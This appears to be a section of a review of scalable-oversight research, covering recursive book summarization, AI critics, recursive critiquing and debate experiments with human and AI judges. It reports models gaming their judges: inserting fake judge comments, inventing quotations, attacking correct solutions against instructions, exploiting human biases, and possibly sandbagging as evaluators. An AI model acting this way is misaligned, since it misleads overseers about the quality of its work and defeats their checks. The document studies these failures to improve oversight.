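Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried breaking a realistic task into smaller ones. A version of GPT-3 summarized short sections of a novel, then summarized those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. At each level, people judged a summary only against the text the model had been given, so they did not have to read the book. The researchers estimated that collecting feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

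For the final test, people read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, matching some human-written ones, but the model's average was well below the human average. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulated from one level to the next. Training on every level worked no better than training on the lowest two levels of one part of each book.

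Splitting the book caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model, given only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Splitting can also lose themes. If resentment builds through dozens of small details, each may be too minor for a chapter summary, and the final summary will then miss a theme that matters to the whole book. Better chapter summaries would not fix this, because the relevant information is in how the chapters fit together.

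### Critiques, and critiques of critiques

A critic is a simpler kind of helper that needs only one level. In the 2022 summary study, people who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found that as models grew, their ability to explain flaws did not clearly catch up with their ability to recognize flawed answers, so a large model may detect problems that its critiques leave out. A model helping to evaluate another might also do worse work than it could, and not disclose this.

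McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also caught more planted bugs than paid programmers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones.

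The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem and a second person reviewed the example, that person agreed that the problem was serious 24% of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" examples. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only examples it had flagged. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether feedback given with the critic's help produces a better model. They call critiques "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling and do not know whether critiques would work for the later steps.

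Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested more levels in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They proposed that critiquing a critique is easier than writing the original critique, and that this pattern continues at higher levels. In their first experiments, which involved only humans, one person critiqued two answers to a multiple-choice question by comparing them and giving their own answer. Another person compared two of these critiques, and a third compared two critiques of critiques. On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for the original answers to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% at the three successive levels of critique.

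Much of that gain came from having more people work on each question. A majority vote among seven people answering separately, which takes about as much effort as the whole series, was right 85.9% of the time. The critiques added about 8 points beyond voting.

In the next experiments, AI models wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and people judged only the last stage. The table shows how often people chose the right answer.

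| Test and AI model | Unaided | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did much better with AI output than without it, and in most cases they were more accurate than the AI output they were judging. This is encouraging, because the models were better than these people at answering the questions alone. But in three of the four cases, accuracy was lower at the last level than at the one before it. The drops were equivalent to one to three questions out of 64, which is too small to show that deeper critiques are harmful, but they weaken the claim that each level makes judging easier.

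AI models mostly failed to improve on their own first answers when they did all the judging. On questions that one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, found hard, it reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when it saw one correct and one incorrect answer, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. A series of critics like this would pass on nearly every error the initial answers shared.

Training can make AI critics more reliable. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and learns from a trained verifier that looks for flaws in them. A second check, called meta-verification, tests the verifier's criticisms, and the paper reports that it greatly reduced the number of invented flaws. As the proofs became harder to check, the developers used more computation to verify them and trained a better verifier on the results, without human labels. This is close to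 the cycle Leike and colleagues had in mind, but the standards for judging mathematical proofs are much clearer than those for novels or transit plans.

No published study seems to have tested either method in full, which would mean training several generations of agents, each with the previous one's help, on work that people could not judge alone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modeling and rewards for individual reasoning steps as ways to supervise AI agents in real use.

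## Does debate help in experiments?

Debate helped in early experiments in which the judge could not see the text that the questions were about. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) showed this with human debaters, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) showed it with language models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

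These studies also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer without an opponent. The researchers told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. This imitates the worst case of RLHF, where a system argues persuasively for answers that people cannot check. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues' AI debaters produced a similar pattern:

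| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed the quotations, so some of the benefit probably came from showing the judge the right passage. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy on all nine of their tasks, but they cautioned that consultancy is probably easy to beat because the consultant so often has to defend a wrong answer.

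### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological topics instead of hiding a text from the judges. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total. In the main one, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to believe that US policy in the 1970s supported early research on them, when it actually restricted an existing market.

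People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase. After a consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance, but they became more confident.

The debate group started below 50%, so people would also have improved by abandoning their first answer and guessing. Even after the debate, the group was wrong about 42% of the time. In another experiment, people answered a question about a related claim that the debate had not covered, and 58.4% were correct, which is not significantly better than guessing.

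Combining several judges' verdicts worked better than relying on one. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterward. Individual judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges.

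A debater could also win by exploiting people's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, a language model rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, either by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or by rearranging information so that an early impression would anchor the reader's judgment.

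Each of 369 people judged one debate. The manipulations raised the manipulated side's win rate by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers manipulated true and false accusations equally often, so this figure measures the influence of rhetoric, not a loss of accuracy. The estimates for the four manipulations ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not be due only to style.

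Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the result may overstate the effect of typical rhetoric. But debate training would select arguments in a similar way, because it reinforces whatever arguments win. It could also adapt those arguments to the particular judge over thousands of rounds, which might produce a larger effect than the one in this experiment.

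### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, gave up many correct answers after the debates, and its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. Most of the AI judges probably knew the relevant facts from their training data and had less to gain than people did.

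Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at when debate helps an AI judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, which the judge could see in full. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison case, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. Unlike the consultants in earlier studies, the proposer never had to defend an assigned answer.

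The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which penalizes a judge that approves nearly everything. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it applies the label with the share of solutions deserving that label that it finds. Suppose the judge approves every solution and 75% of them are correct. Its accuracy is 75%, but its F1 scores are 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

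Debate raised macro-F1 substantially for three of the five model pairs. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself, first without a critic and then with one.

| Task | Debater / judge | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
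| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion without testing it. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment cannot show which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

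Where debate helped, the judge's approval rate for incorrect solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge did not reject many more correct ones. In training, approving an incorrect solution does more harm than rejecting a correct one. Adding a second consultant did not have the same benefit on the programming problems, which suggests the judge needed criticism, not just more to read.

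Most of the gain came from the critic's first message. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only that message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange, and the two groups' macro-F1 scores were statistically indistinguishable. For labeling finished solutions, one critique worked as well as a debate and took fewer messages. Longer debates may still help with questions that people have to break into many parts, as in Irving and colleagues' proposal.

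### Training with debate

The studies above tested whether debate helps a judge reach a verdict. Training the debaters on the judge's verdicts, as in the 2018 proposal, creates a further danger called judge hacking, in which a debater wins reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

Without an opponent, a model can quickly learn to win a judge's approval without becoming more accurate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with other models as judges. In one case, the judge's approval of a model's answers to test questions rose from 69% to 90%, while the model's accuracy went from 61% to 59%. Even the strongest of the main judges accepted a neatly written solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Training the same model on the true answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points,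 so it had room to improve more than it did with the judges. Better judges were fooled less, but none of the 12 combinations of model and judge improved accuracy by more than 4 points on average.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge replaces the human one. The task was competition mathematics, and each round of training worked as follows.

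1. The generator, Alice, solves a problem.
2. The critic, Bob, reads her solution and argues against it.
3. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes favor Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, and it learns from both roles. The judge does not learn during training. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results. In a companion article with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that Bob's only job is to make Alice's reward more accurate.

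For comparison, the researchers trained Alice with the same judge but no critic, and also with the true answers as her reward. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two methods:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The percentage sounds larger than the 2-point gain behind it, and the 77.3% comes from a single training run. The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With debate, the judge stayed reliable much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

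On a real task without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy peaked. They would see only the reward, which kept rising in the run without a critic as the answers got worse, so they would get the 72.6% model only if they happened to stop training at the right moment. With debate, stopping too late would lower accuracy only slightly, so a stable judge is more useful than the extra 2 points.

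Bob learned to hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. This was probably because Alice gets a low reward for good and bad solutions alike if Bob nearly always wins, so she learns little about which solutions are better. The researchers solved this by limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default, but acknowledge that a critique may then be too short to explain a subtle error.

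In some runs, the researchers told Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but they rewarded him for winning, and he learned to attack correct solutions anyway. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare his intended role to that of a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that he may lie as long as Alice's first solution is good, but they say his bold type, capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws do not inspire confidence.

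The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Bob now often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge tended to believe him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique is enough may therefore not apply to training with a weak judge.

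Further tests suggest that the judge limits what debate can achieve, since a critic that can identify the right answer may still struggle to convince a weak judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train Bob to label solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it fairly well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly.

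Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to learn. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and favoring those the judge rated highest. On programming problems and formal proofs, adding a critic reduced judge hacking, but selecting the critic's most effective critiques made no clear difference. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main analysis, and acknowledges that its method may have put too little pressure on the judge for the value of a stronger critic to show.

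Other attempts at debate training had more trouble. Kenton and colleagues report that a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues also made the generator more accurate at mathematics, but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse during training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on the prover-estimator protocol with rewards designed to match the theory, but still report misaligned incentives.

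### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can check whether the judge was right. Debate is meant for tasks with less clear-cut answers, where Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to recognize. Their experiment also scored only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct.

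None of the experiments had people judge systems far more capable than themselves. Carro and colleagues' participants knew less than the debaters about particular topics, but the questions were simple factual ones that did not require long chains of reasoning. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, the judge alone could solve about 67% of the problems, compared with 74.7% for the best model trained with debate. The studies with human judges did not train the AI debaters on those judges' verdicts, so they don't show how well people would resist debaters trained to persuade them. Short critiques also leave little room for obfuscated arguments.
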